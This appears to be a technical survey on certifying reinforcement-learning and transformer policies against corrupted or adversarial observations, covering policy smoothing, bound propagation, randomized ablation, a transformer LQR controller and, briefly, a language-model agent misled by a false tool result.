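The proof works because each item affects exactly w predictions and then drops out of the input. With ε = 0.1σ, an item can lower the expected score of each of these predictions by about 0.04. The average score therefore falls by at most 0.20 for w = 5 and 0.80 for w = 20, regardless of the stream's length. From w = 26, the bound is useless because it allows a loss greater than 1. The experiments covered spoken keywords and the recognition of human activities from motion sensors. They used short windows, mostly w = 2, and shorter windows gave better guarantees.

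This bound doesn't apply to an agent, because a wrong action changes what the agent observes next. The streaming proof covers only direct persistence, while policy smoothing also covers indirect persistence, which makes its guarantee weaken as the run gets longer.

### Later certificates for total reward

Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, bound average reward differently. They limit how far an attack can move the probability distribution over whole runs, then find the lowest average reward possible within that limit. This is a convex optimization problem with two unknowns, so a standard solver can handle it. They choose the unknowns using 1,000 runs and compute the final bound using 10,000 new ones.

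Mu and colleagues obtained higher bounds than Kumar and colleagues on Cartpole and Freeway, especially at larger budgets. The advantage shrank as the noise increased. Mu and colleagues suggest that reward varies more across noisier runs, which makes the averages they rely on less accurate.

The improvement probably comes from better use of the samples. If we know the exact distribution of total reward under noise, Kumar and colleagues' bound on its average is already the best possible, because a single one-step game can reach the worst case for every score at once. Mu and colleagues' theoretical analysis compares their method with a version that divides the reward into a limited number of thresholds, and their method can avoid the loss this division causes.

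They also certify total reward against attacks limited in ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes over the run. Their printed formula is evidently a misprint, since it gives a positive distance between the clean and attacked distributions even when the attacker changes nothing. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) proves that the correct value for a limit of ε is $2\Phi(\epsilon/2\sigma) - 1$.

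Li and colleagues extend the method to agents that should avoid bad outcomes as well as earn a high average reward. Their objective is approximately the average reward minus a penalty proportional to the reward's variance. Training with this penalty generally gave higher certified minimums than ordinary training, even when the certificate covered only the average reward. Strengthening the penalty improved results up to a point, after which it made them worse.

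The pattern can be illustrated with a machine that wears out and an agent that must decide when to repair it. A cautious agent repairs early, so a somewhat wrong reading of the wear often doesn't change its decision. An extremely cautious agent repairs so early that the cost outweighs the benefit.

Li and colleagues' derivation assumes that the attacker perturbs only the initial state. This assumption loses no generality for ℓ2 budgets, because Kumar and colleagues proved that an adaptive attacker can do no more damage in the worst case than one who perturbs only the initial state. The same is true for ℓ1 budgets, since a perturbation's ℓ2 norm is never larger than its ℓ1 norm. Li and colleagues also state their framework for higher norms, where the assumption would matter because an attacker who spreads small errors over many steps can reach a larger ℓ2 norm than one who attacks once.

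### The price of the noise

Every certificate in this family applies to the noisy agent, whose reward without an attack may be much lower than the original agent's. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) reports that, as a result, the certified average is well below what the same agent earns without noise and falls quickly to zero as the attacker's budget grows.

More noise lowers B/σ but also makes the agent fail more often. Suppose B = 1 and the agent succeeds in 95% of runs at σ = 1, which guarantees a success rate of at least 74% under corruption. Doubling σ improves the guarantee only if the agent still succeeds in more than about 87% of runs. At 80%, the guarantee would fall to 63%.

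Earlier work simply trained the policy on noisy observations, whereas Wang and colleagues train it to increase the size of attack the certificate covers. Their method, CAMP, derives a bound for each step, includes these bounds in the training objective, and keeps the policy close to a second network that learns the task in the ordinary way. They report up to twice the certified average reward of earlier training methods. CAMP is designed for agents that choose among a fixed set of actions.

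A long window might let a policy tolerate a larger σ with the same success rate, provided that the program adds the noise only once per frame. If a quantity stays constant for twenty steps, averaging the twenty noisy frames reduces the error from σ to about 0.22σ. Kumar and colleagues' agents read at most five frames, so their experiments give little evidence about how large this benefit would be for a transformer with a window of 20 or 50.

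### Large errors and discrete inputs

The budget B limits the size of the attack, so policy smoothing handles many small errors better than one large one. An Atari frame in these experiments has 84 × 84 pixels. If each pixel ranges from 0 to 1, changing a frame from all black to all white is a perturbation of ℓ2 size 84. Reaching B/σ = 1 would then require noise with a standard deviation of 84, which would destroy the image.

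The reward-poisoning attacks on the bandit agent raise the same problem. An attacker who can lower about 200 rewards by 3 each has an ℓ2 budget of about 42, while the true average rewards all lie between 0 and 1. No agent could learn which arm is best from rewards with that much noise.

Gaussian noise also requires inputs that can change by small amounts, and words cannot. A program could add noise to the vectors that represent words inside a network, but an attacker who replaces one word with another may move the vector much further than the noise can hide.

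Randomness can also be added to the agent's actions. To certify against an attacker who changes a limited number of actions, Mu and colleagues make the agent choose a random wrong action with some probability at each step. This is practical in Cartpole, which has only two actions. But a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, and randomly replacing a fraction of the ones it chooses would damage the text that it has to read.

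### An attacker who can edit the memory

Policy smoothing protects an observation only against changes made before the agent adds noise and stores it. If an attacker can change a stored frame after that, no noise hides the change, and the theorem gives no guarantee, however small the edit is. Kumar and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot reach the memory, which is less plausible for an agent that keeps its history in a file or database that other programs can write to.

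Redrawing the noise at each step would restore a guarantee in that case. The agent would treat the whole window as a new observation and add new noise to all of it after any edits had been made. The theorem would then apply as before, but the budget would have to cover the changes to every stored frame at every reading. The streaming bound also allows an attacker to change stored items again in each window, with ε averaged over all readings.

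An edit of size $e$ that stays in the memory for $K$ readings uses $\sqrt{K}e$ of the budget, the same factor of $\sqrt{K}$ as before. With $K = 20$, the agent can tolerate edits only 0.22 times as large as the sensor errors it could tolerate with fixed noise. If the attacker can edit the recorded actions, the program must also add noise to them, and Gaussian noise does not work for actions such as "left" and "right".

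## Certifying each action when part of the history is corrupted

Policy smoothing bounds the total reward but lets individual actions change, and it protects poorly against a few large errors. Per-step certificates are stricter because together they can show that a corrupted run is identical to the clean one.

Two main methods can prove that corruption does not change an action. A verifier can calculate how far the corruption could move each number inside the network, or the policy can run on many small parts of its history and choose the action by vote. Either proof must cover every stored observation that may be false, not just the newest one. The agent can check the proof during a run without knowing the clean history, because the clean window is one of those the threat model allows around the received window, and the proof shows that the action is the same for all of them.

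### Tracking bounds through the network

The simplest method is interval bound propagation. It replaces each uncertain input with an interval containing all its possible values, then calculates an interval for every number in each layer up to the output. If the lower bound on the chosen action's score is above the upper bound on every other action's score, no allowed corruption can change the choice.

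Intervals do not capture how numbers depend on one another. Suppose an uncertain input x lies between −1 and 1, and the network gives action A the score x + 1 and action B the score x. A's score is always 1 higher, but its interval runs from 0 to 2 and B's from −1 to 1. The intervals overlap, so interval bounds alone cannot certify A. A linear relaxation bounds each number from above and below by linear functions of the input. The verifier can then subtract B's score from A's and find that the difference is always 1.

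In *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020), Shi, Zhang and colleagues used linear relaxations to build what they describe as the first verifier for transformers. Their models classified sentences as positive or negative, and the verifier calculated a radius within which the vector for one word could move without changing the answer. For a three-layer model trained on Yelp reviews, linear relaxations certified an average radius of 0.072, compared with less than a billionth for interval bounds.

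### Why attention loosens the bounds

Attention multiplies uncertain numbers together twice, first queries by keys to get the scores, then attention weights by values to get the output. A product is not linear, so the verifier has to bound it with one plane above and one below. For x and y between 0 and 1, the planes that Shi and colleagues use give 0 ≤ xy ≤ x. At x = 1 and y = 0.2, the product is 0.2 but the upper bound is 1. If both factors can vary by r in either direction, the upper plane can be too high by as much as 4r². This gap is small when r is small, but each layer starts from the previous layer's bounds, so r tends to grow with depth.

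The bound xy ≤ y is also true, and sometimes tighter. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the two. The smaller of x and y would be the best upper bound, but it is not a plane, and a verifier that kept both planes for every product would soon have exponentially many to track. They use the mixture

$$(1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,y, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

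which is a plane and always a valid upper bound. An optimizer then adjusts the α of every product in the network to improve the final bound.

The softmax loosens the bounds further. If twenty tokens have equal scores, each has a weight of 0.05. If every score can be off by 1 in either direction, each weight can lie anywhere between 0.007 and 0.28. The twenty upper limits add up to 5.6, although the weights always add up to 1. If all twenty values are 10, the output must be 10, but a verifier that bounds each weight separately would allow anything from 1.4 to 56. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) describes a verifier that tightens its bounds by also requiring the weights to add up to 1.

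*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that the softmax is not the main difficulty. If the values are fixed and only the scores are uncertain, sorting the values gives the exact worst case. When the query and a key vary together, the problem is NP-hard even for one attention head reading two tokens, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. If the scores can also move by a moderate amount, no efficient method can always come within 1/200 of the output's range, unless P = NP. With a fixed query, however, the exact worst case is easy to compute.

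In a window policy, the newest token supplies the query for the next action. Suppose one older observation is false and its score can be off by 1 in the example above. In the first layer the query is correct, so only that score is uncertain. The false observation's weight lies between 0.019 and 0.125, and each of the others lies between 0.046 and 0.052. From the second layer on, the query depends on the false observation, so all twenty scores are uncertain. If the newest observation is the false one, all twenty are uncertain from the first layer. The action should therefore be hardest to certify at the step when the false observation arrives.

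### What verifiers can handle

Shi and colleagues compared their certified radius with the distance to the nearest word in the vocabulary that changed the answer. The true limit lies between the two. The table gives the certified radius as an average percentage of that distance, in the ℓ2 norm.

| Layers | Yelp reviews | Stanford Sentiment Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 69% |
| 2 | 14% | 50% |
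| 3 | 7% | 29% |

Shi and colleagues used models with four attention heads and a hidden size of 256, and sentences of at most 32 words. They also removed the variance term from layer normalization to get tighter bounds. They considered large pretrained models such as BERT too hard to verify tightly.

Liu and colleagues verified models with up to six layers and a hidden size of 512, as well as TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. They too perturbed one word at a time. Their certified radius was about the same as that of Shi and colleagues' method for one-layer models and up to 3.6 times as large for six-layer models. They still describe transformer verification as at a very early stage.

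Ataei computed bounds for each of the 144 attention heads in the language model GPT-2 small. They were tighter than those of standard linear relaxation on every head, typically by a factor of four to twenty. The bounds cover individual heads but not the whole network.

None of these three papers verifies a policy, but a Decision Transformer would suit their methods in one respect. If the recorded actions and returns-to-go are correct, one false observation changes only one of the 60 tokens in a 20-step window, much like one changed word in a sentence. However, any of the observations could be the false one, so the verifier has to check all 20 positions. If three may be false, there are 1,140 combinations to check.

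The size of the error is a bigger problem, because under sparse corruption a false observation can have any value. The verifier must therefore cover the sensor's full range, and the resulting bounds would probably be far too loose to certify anything.

### Voting over parts of the history

In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) developed a method for errors of any size. They hide randomly chosen parts of an image from a classifier, repeat this many times, and return the most common answer. An attacker who changes a few pixels can affect only the answers given when at least one of those pixels is visible.

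In a window policy, each voter would see r of the K stored observations, and the program would mark the rest as hidden. If k observations are false, the share of voters that see at least one of them is

$$D = 1 - \binom{K-k}{r} \Big/ \binom{K}{r}.$$

If the corruption affects D voters, the rest vote as they would with a clean history. In the worst case, all D switch from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by 2D. The action therefore cannot change if the winner leads by more than 2D.

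With K = 20, one false observation and r = 5, D is 0.25, so the winner must lead by more than 50 percentage points, for example 76% to 24%. With three false observations, D rises to about 0.60 and the required lead exceeds 100 points, so no action can be certified. If each voter sees only two observations instead of five, D falls to about 0.28 and certification is possible again. The table gives the lead the winner must exceed, in percentage points.

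| Observations each voter sees | One false | Two false | Three false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 20 | 39 | 57 |
| 3 | 30 | 57 | 81 |
| 5 | 50 | 89 | impossible |

Voters that see less of the input are easier to protect but choose worse actions. Levine and Feizi's method worked on images because pixels are highly redundant. On MNIST, whose handwritten digits have 784 pixels each, the median certificate covered changes to 8 pixels. With 8 changed pixels, the formula above gives a D below one half only if each voter sees at most 64 pixels, or 8% of the image. Against actual attacks, the median image withstood changes to 31 pixels, about four times the certified number. A window of 20 observations usually has much less redundancy, and one false observation makes up 5% of it.

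The voters would need training on histories with hidden observations. Hu and colleagues' DeFog is a natural starting point, since it learned from runs with up to 90% of the frames missing, the same share hidden when r = 2. The program would have to fill the gaps by repeating only frames the voter is allowed to see, or a hidden false frame could affect the vote.

With r = 2 there are only 190 possible voters, so the program can run all of them and count the votes exactly. With r = 5 there are 15,504, so it would probably have to run a random sample of them. The certificate at each step would then have a small chance of being wrong, and these chances add up over a long run.

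### The newest observation must also be hidden

If every voter always saw the newest observation, the vote would protect only the nineteen older ones, and a false observation would affect all the voters at the step when it arrived. The program therefore has to be able to hide the newest observation too. With r = 5, 75% of the voters choose an action without seeing it, and with r = 2, 90% do. These voters have to estimate the current state from older observations and recorded actions.

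The agent then reacts late to real changes. Suppose the situation changes suddenly, and each voter switches to the right new action if its input includes at least one observation made since the change. With r = 5, the vote tolerates at most two false observations and changes when the third new observation arrives. With r = 2, it tolerates at most five and changes at the sixth. The delay grows with the tolerance because a vote that ignores up to two false observations also ignores the first two true observations of a change.

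A delay of two steps may not matter for a slow vehicle but could make a balancing robot fall. A longer window doesn't avoid the delay if the vote must still tolerate the same number of false observations.

A more general limit applies to any method of proof. Suppose a warning light comes on and stays on while nothing else in the window changes, and the policy brakes once the window contains four frames that show the light. One step earlier, the window contained three. The two windows differ in exactly one frame, so an attacker who can replace one frame can turn either window into the other. Because the policy acts differently on them, neither action can be certified against this attacker.

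When a policy reacts to a light changing, an attacker who can replace whole frames can always shift the reaction by a step, so no proof can show that every action in the run stays the same. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range is less of a problem, because the light changes some pixels by much more than that. But if the scene changes so slowly that consecutive observations differ by less than the allowed error, the same argument applies whenever the policy switches actions.

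### From matching actions to matching runs

If every action has a certificate, the result extends to the whole run by induction. The proof compares a corrupted run with the clean run that has the same random events.

1. At the start, both runs are in the same state and have no recorded actions.
2. Suppose that at step t the states and all recorded actions still match. The true observations match as well, so the two windows differ only in the false observations.
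3. The certificate covers every such difference, so the policy takes the same action in both runs.
4. The same action and the same random events lead to the same next state and the same reward. The newly recorded action also matches, so the argument applies again at step t + 1.

The corrupted run therefore has the same total reward as the clean run, and indirect persistence never begins. A Decision Transformer's return-to-go also stays correct, as long as the attacker cannot falsify rewards.

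The random events include any randomness in the policy itself. If the policy samples its action, a false observation that raises an action's probability from 0.60 to 0.61 changes the sampled action in about 1% of draws, even when both runs use the same random numbers. The induction therefore works best for policies that always choose the highest-scoring action.

Nobody can repeat a real run with the same gusts of wind, but the comparison is still useful. If 95% of a large number of simulated clean runs have a certificate at every step, an attacker within the threat model can change the outcome of at most about 5% of runs, apart from sampling error.

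### One step without a certificate

Suppose every step of a 1,000-step run has a certificate except step 400. If the policy takes a different action there, the window records that action, and the state at step 401 and every later observation may differ from the clean run. By step 420, all twenty stored observations may differ, even though the sensor is working. The certificates for the 600 later steps no longer apply, because they were computed for the clean run's windows, which don't occur in this run. The agent could compute new certificates during the new run, but they would show only that further false observations have no effect.

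Even a high certification rate can leave most long runs with at least one uncertified action. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) certified more than 99.6% of actions in each of four Atari games, for errors of up to 1/255 in every pixel. At a rate of 99.6%, if uncertified steps occurred independently at random, a 1,000-step run would have about a 1.8% chance of containing none.

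| Game | Certified actions | Chance of a fully certified run |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100.0% | 100% |
| RoadRunner | 99.98% | 82% |
| Freeway | 99.94% | 55% |
| BankHeist | 99.69% | 4% |

This calculation is only illustrative, since uncertified steps probably cluster at moments when two actions have similar scores.

Nie and colleagues obtained these rates with a network built so that no action score can change by more than the largest change in any input coordinate. If every coordinate is off by at most ε, the best action's score can fall by at most ε and the runner-up's can rise by at most ε. The choice is therefore safe if the best action leads by at least 2ε, which the agent can check by running the network once. They trained the network to copy a standard agent and to keep this lead large.

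A network of this kind could read a whole window without needing a larger lead, because its limit applies to each coordinate separately. Dot-product attention cannot give the same guarantee for all inputs because it has no global Lipschitz constant. Nie and colleagues used fully connected layers and did not test long windows.

### Searching the runs an attacker could cause

A missing certificate doesn't have to end the proof if the verifier can follow what happens next. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, do this for agents that estimate the value of each action and choose the highest. At each step, CROP adds Gaussian noise to the observation many times and averages the estimates. The averages change only gradually as the observation moves, which gives a radius within which the chosen action cannot change:

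$$r_t = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right).$$

Here σ and $\Phi^{-1}$ mean the same as in policy smoothing, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the averaged values of the best action and the runner-up, rescaled to between 0 and 1. If $q_1$ = 0.7 and $q_2$ = 0.5, the radius is about 0.26σ. More noise makes the averages smoother but also brings them closer together, so the best σ depends on the game.

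If the attack is smaller than the radius at every step and the environment is deterministic, then by the induction above no action changes and the agent gets its clean reward. If the attack is larger than the radius at some steps, CROP computes which other actions the attacker could cause there, simulates each of them, and continues the search from the resulting states. The guarantee is the lowest total reward among these runs.

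If the attacker can choose between two actions at each of 30 steps, more than a billion runs are possible. Wu and colleagues shorten the search by dropping branches that cannot matter and reusing results for states already searched. For many attack sizes, the certified minimum equaled the reward under an actual attack, so the guarantee was exact. In Pong, the search gave a useful minimum only with little noise and against weak attacks.

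CROP treats everything the network reads at step t as a single state, which the attacker can shift by up to ε in ℓ2 norm. This covers a stack of frames if ε is large enough to bound the combined change to all of them. The guarantee is then pessimistic, because it allows for an attacker who can change every stored frame again at each step.

A window also makes the search require more computation. For a memoryless agent, two branches that reach the same state have the same future, so the program can search that future once. For a window policy, their futures can still differ until their stored observations and actions also match, which takes up to K more steps if both branches choose the same actions from that state on.

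### Continuous actions

The induction works only if the actions match exactly. An Atari agent chooses from a short list of moves, so a small change in its scores often leaves its choice the same. A policy for a walking robot outputs joint torques, and almost any change in its input changes them slightly. Bound propagation can still show that each torque stays within a narrow range, but the corrupted run differs from the clean one after the first step.

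Rounding each torque to a coarse grid would restore exact matches at most steps. It would fail whenever a torque was close to the boundary between two grid values, which is almost certain to happen in a long run. To guarantee a whole run, a proof would have to allow small differences between the runs and show that the robot and its controller together keep them small.

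## A transformer controller with closed-loop guarantees

Control theory has tools for proving this when the system is linear. *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers* (Bin Mohaya, AL-Sunni and colleagues, 2026) applies them to a transformer that controls many different machines from a window of past measurements. The group introduced the controller in a March 2026 paper with the same main title and published its guarantees in a letter that September. The letter assumes exact measurements and leaves noisy ones to future work, so the effect of a false measurement has to be checked separately for each guarantee.

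### One network for 28 systems

A linear system changes state by the rule

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t,$$

where the state $x_t$ might hold joint angles and velocities, and the control $u_t$ the motor torques. The controller should bring the state to zero at the lowest total cost, which is the sum of $x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t$ over all steps. Q sets the price of being away from zero and R the price of effort. The best controller is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), $u_t = -K x_t$, where K follows from A, B, Q and R. It needs only the current state, but the engineer must know A and B.

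The transformer never receives A or B. Its context holds the 13 most recent states, taken 0.02 seconds apart, with Q and R attached to each. The transformer has to infer which system it is controlling from how the states evolve, and the older states serve only this purpose.

Bin Mohaya and colleagues trained the network to imitate LQR on simulated runs of 15 systems, including a pendulum, a DC motor and a six-joint arm. For each of 13 further systems, they fine-tuned a copy of the network on a few runs. The controller was stable in all 9,675 test runs of the March paper. Its median cost was 0.022% above the optimum on the first 15 systems and 0.19% on the other 13.

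The controller's context excludes past controls because a policy that takes its own outputs as input can accumulate errors. A false measurement is therefore an input to exactly 13 decisions, spanning 0.26 seconds, and can affect later decisions only through the machine's state.

### The bound on imitation error

The letter's first theorem concerns the training loss. With probability at least 1 − ζ, the network's average loss on new LQR runs exceeds that of the best possible network of the same design by at most

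$$2\left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{\xi} + \Lambda\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\zeta)}{2NJ}}\right).$$

Here NJ is the number of training runs, Λ is the largest possible loss, ξ is the scale of the loss, and M is the number of networks needed to approximate every network of this design to within ε. More training runs make the bound smaller.

Bin Mohaya and colleagues point out that this does not certify the controller in use. The theorem covers windows produced by LQR, but in a real run the network's own actions produce the windows. The loss also grows only logarithmically with the error. With ξ = 1, an action that is off by 10 standard deviations has a loss of 4.6, and one that is off by 100 has a loss of 9.2, although the second adds 100 times as much to the control cost. A controller can therefore have a low average loss and still make rare errors that add a lot to the control cost.

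### A region the state cannot leave

Write $e_t = u_t + Kx_t$ for the difference between the network's control and LQR's. The state then follows

$$x_{t+1} = (A - BK)\,x_t + B e_t.$$

Without errors, the state shrinks to zero. If no error is larger than c, the state stays bounded. For example, in a one-dimensional system with A − BK = 0.9 and B = 1, a state within 10c of zero stays within 10c, because 0.9 × 10c + c = 10c.

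To get the bound c, Bin Mohaya and colleagues assume that the network's inputs and the LQR controls are both bounded within an operating region. The network's output is then bounded too, so the error can't exceed the largest network output plus the largest LQR control. If the errors are too small to push the state out of the operating region, a run that starts close enough to zero never leaves it. Under the same assumptions, another theorem bounds the distance between this run and the LQR run from the same starting state. In the one-dimensional example, that bound is about 10c.

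These guarantees are weaker than they look, because c does not depend on how well the network imitates LQR. A controller that did nothing would have the error $Kx_t$, which is also below c, so the proof would show that the machine stays in the region without any control. The condition therefore cannot hold for a machine that falls over by itself, such as an inverted pendulum. Bin Mohaya and colleagues do not calculate the constants for any of the 28 systems.

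### Certifying cost from sampled runs

The main certificate avoids the bound c and measures the errors directly. Write $V(x) = x^\top P x$ for the lowest possible cost of a run that starts in state x, where the matrix P comes from solving the LQR problem. Under any controller, a run of τ steps then costs exactly

$$V(x_0) + \sum_{t<\tau} e_t^\top W e_t - V(x_\tau),$$

with $W = R + B^\top P B$. The sum of the weighted squared errors, divided by the optimal cost, is therefore an upper bound on the relative excess cost of the run. Call it X. The procedure for each system is as follows:

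1. Simulate 200 calibration runs, and set the threshold to the largest X among them.
2. Simulate 1,000 new validation runs of 500 steps each, and count how many exceed the threshold.
3. Use the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) formula to turn this count into an upper bound on the probability that a new run exceeds the threshold, with 95% confidence.

The runs that set the threshold must be separate from the 1,000 validation runs. Otherwise, no validation run could exceed the threshold, and the count would be meaningless. The guarantee holds even if steps within a run depend on each other, because each run counts as one sample. The threshold in the Trust Guided Decision Transformer has no such guarantee because it compares individual steps.

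Each run drew new physical parameters within 10% of their nominal values, one of nine cost settings, and a new starting state. The table gives six of the 28 results.

| System | Threshold for excess cost | Runs above it, of 1,000 | Bound on probability | Median excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | 0.0005% | 16 | 2.4% | 0.0001% |
| Six-joint arm | 0.15% | 8 | 1.4% | 0.04% |
| Triple mass-spring | 2.0% | 21 | 3.0% | 0.33% |
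| Lotka-Volterra | 33% | 0 | 0.3% | 0.08% |
| Segway | 600% | 1 | 0.5% | 13% |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,100% | 6 | 1.2% | 4.4% |

Across all 28 systems, the bound on the probability was at most 3.1%. Nine systems had thresholds below 1%, and twenty had thresholds below 10%. Each bound holds individually with 95% confidence. For 95% confidence that all 28 hold at once, the largest bound rises to just under 3.8%.

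A small probability of exceeding the cost threshold means little if the threshold is high. The inverted pendulum's certificate allows a cost twelve times the optimum, and costs in validation runs were as high as 63 times the optimum. The certificate also covers only the 500 simulated steps, or ten seconds.

Bin Mohaya and colleagues used the same method to test whether the state stays in a region. For four systems with two state variables, they set the region from 200 runs and checked it on 1,000 new ones. At most five runs per system failed, all because they started outside the region, so the failure probability is at most 1.1% with 95% confidence. This statistical bound does not depend on the uncalculated constants.

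### One false measurement in the window

Suppose the measurement at step j is false and all others are correct. The imitation bound is still true, but it doesn't apply here because it covers only windows from LQR runs with correct measurements.

The region guarantee still holds if the false value lies within the operating region, since the proof uses only the size of the network's inputs. If the value lies outside, that assumption fails and the proof no longer bounds the network's output. But each block of the network ends in a layer normalization, which still caps the block's output. Using this cap, the same proof would cover any false measurements, even 13 chosen by an attacker, provided the resulting region still fits. The bound on the distance from the LQR run would hold in the same way. Both guarantees are robust because they already allow for the worst controls the network can produce.

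The cost formula also remains exact, because the false measurement does not change the machine's dynamics. If the network acted optimally again from step j+13, the total excess cost would be the sum of 13 terms, one for each decision that used the false value. W already includes the later cost of bringing the state back. In the one-dimensional example, 13 controls that are each off by e displace the state by 7.5e, and the displacement takes another 41 steps to fall below 0.1e.

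However, the network probably wouldn't act optimally again so soon. It infers the system from how the states evolve under good control. The wrong controls cause movements that a well-controlled machine would not make, and the window doesn't include the controls, which could explain them. Every measurement in the window is correct from step j+13, but these movements stay in it up to step j+24.

Results on a simpler task suggest that this kind of inference is fragile. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) studied transformers that infer a linear relationship from examples in their context. They proved that an attacker who replaces any single example can make a one-layer linear transformer output any chosen number, because the model cannot filter out outliers. Larger GPT-2-style models were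 also vulnerable, though training against attacks helped considerably. The controller makes a similar inference, but its output is capped, so an attacker could not make it output an arbitrary number.

The letter's cost certificate is based on runs with no false measurements, so it does not bound the cost when a measurement is false.

### Sampling the faults

The theorem holds for any distribution of independent runs, so an engineer could extend the certificate by adding a random fault to each run. The distribution would have to cover the fault's time, duration and size, and the sensor it affects. The simulator would have to keep the false value in the window for all 13 decisions instead of drawing a new error at each reading. It would also have to compute X from the true states. Both the calibration and the validation runs would need faults.

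Rare faults need their own validation runs. If 1% of runs contain a fault and all of those runs fail, about ten of the 1,000 validation runs would fail, and the certificate would bound the failure probability at 1.7%, which looks harmless. If the engineer instead put a fault in all 1,000 runs, every run would fail and the problem would be obvious.

In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) propose certifying a policy by testing it with random noise added to its observations and actions in each episode. An episode counts as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds a safety limit. The binomial formula then gives a separate bound for each noise level, which shows the levels at which the policy is reliable enough to use. For a window policy, the tester must also clear the window between episodes, or a false observation could carry over into the next episode and the episodes would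 no longer be independent.

*Generalizable Output Feedback Optimal Control via Transformers Without Explicit State Estimation* (AL-Sunni, Bin Mohaya and colleagues, 2026) extended the transformer controller to systems with random disturbances and noisy, partial measurements. The new controller reads the last 20 measurements. Its median excess cost was 0.4% on the 15 training systems and 1.0% on the others after fine-tuning. The paper leaves certificates to future work.

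The optimal controller for such systems is recurrent, so a false measurement fades from its memory gradually, whereas the transformer drops it after 20 steps. AL-Sunni and colleagues measure excess cost by comparing the network with the optimal controller when both read the same measurements. This suits ordinary noise, but a gross fault would mislead both, and a network that copied the optimal controller's mistake exactly would have zero excess cost.

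If faults are rare enough, the certificate for clean runs covers them without new simulations. If at most 0.5% of runs contain a fault, the probability of exceeding the threshold rises by at most 0.5 percentage points, whatever the faults do. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) uses a more general correction of this kind for cases where deployment conditions differ from calibration conditions by a known amount.

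### Chance faults and chosen faults

A certificate based on random samples bounds how often harmful faults occur, but an attacker can choose a harmful one every time. Suppose a fault changes one reading in a 500-step run, on one of four sensors, to one of 20 values, which gives 40,000 possible faults. If 40 of them crash the machine, a random fault has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash, and 1,000 random tests have a 37% chance of finding none of the 40. A certified crash probability of at most 0.3% would be correct, but an attacker who knew one of the 40 faults could crash the machine in every run.

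More samples lower the bound but do not remove this problem in general. To show with 95% confidence that at most one random fault in a million is harmful, an engineer needs about three million runs without a failure. This small example has only 40,000 faults, so that bound allows at most 0.04 harmful ones, which rules out any harmful fault at the same confidence. But when faults can take continuous values or combine across several steps, a harmful set can be too small to find with any practical number of samples.

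*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) measured how much faster a search finds failures than random testing does. The search chose each episode's starting conditions using a network that had learned from the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the agent. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find one failure.

| Task | Random testing | Search |
|---|---|---|
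| Simulated driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Simulated humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

The search drew its candidates from the same distribution as the random tests. An attacker who can also falsify measurements has more options. A search that finds no failure also does not prove that none exists.

If the certificate's tests used a trained attacker, the guarantee would cover only that attacker. Zhang and colleagues showed that the worst possible attacker on observations is the solution to another reinforcement learning problem, in which the attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's. Sampled runs against the exact solution would give a guarantee against every attacker under the same limits. In practice, a neural network only approximates this solution, so a stronger attacker may exist.

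Policy smoothing also relies on sampled runs, but its theorem extends the result to every attacker within the budget. A certificate based on sampled faults has no theorem that extends its result to the worst case.

A margin on the threshold could supply the connection. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) describes a method that raises a calibrated threshold by an upper bound on how far an attack can move the score. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses neural network verification to cover the worst case for single predictions. For the transformer controller, the margin would have to limit how much any allowed false measurements can raise X over all 500 steps. The only error bound Bin Mohaya and colleagues prove is c, which allows for the worst possible control at every step, so a margin based on it would be far too large to be useful.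 A tighter margin would require both a verifier to bound the change in each control over the 13-state window and a proof that the machine's response keeps the later changes small.

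## Language-model agents that read a false tool result

The transformer controller rereads 13 measurements and none of its own outputs. At each step, a language-model agent rereads its whole context, which holds the user's instructions, the results of earlier tool calls and everything the model has written so far. It then writes some reasoning and either calls another tool or gives its answer. The program running the agent appends the new text to the context, which can grow to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

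In an invented example, a scientist asks an agent on 2 February to plan a grant application. At step 10, the agent searches for the deadline and the search tool returns 14 May, but the true deadline is 14 March. The agent writes in its reasoning that fourteen weeks remain, saves a schedule to a file, and emails a colleague to ask for a budget by 1 May. After step 80, the program replaces the context with a short summary, a process called compaction.

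The model reads the false result at every step from 11 to 80, so direct persistence lasts 70 steps. It ends at compaction, not after a fixed K. By then the wrong date also appears in the agent's reasoning, the schedule, the email and probably the summary. Deleting the search result would leave these copies in place. If nobody corrects the date by 14 March, the agent cannot recover.

### Early wrong turns in a conversation

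An error can also start with the model itself. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including Python functions, database queries and school mathematics. In one problem, the model has to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs, and the fact that some melt is a separate piece. A model that answers too early has to guess what is missing, and its guess stays in the conversation.

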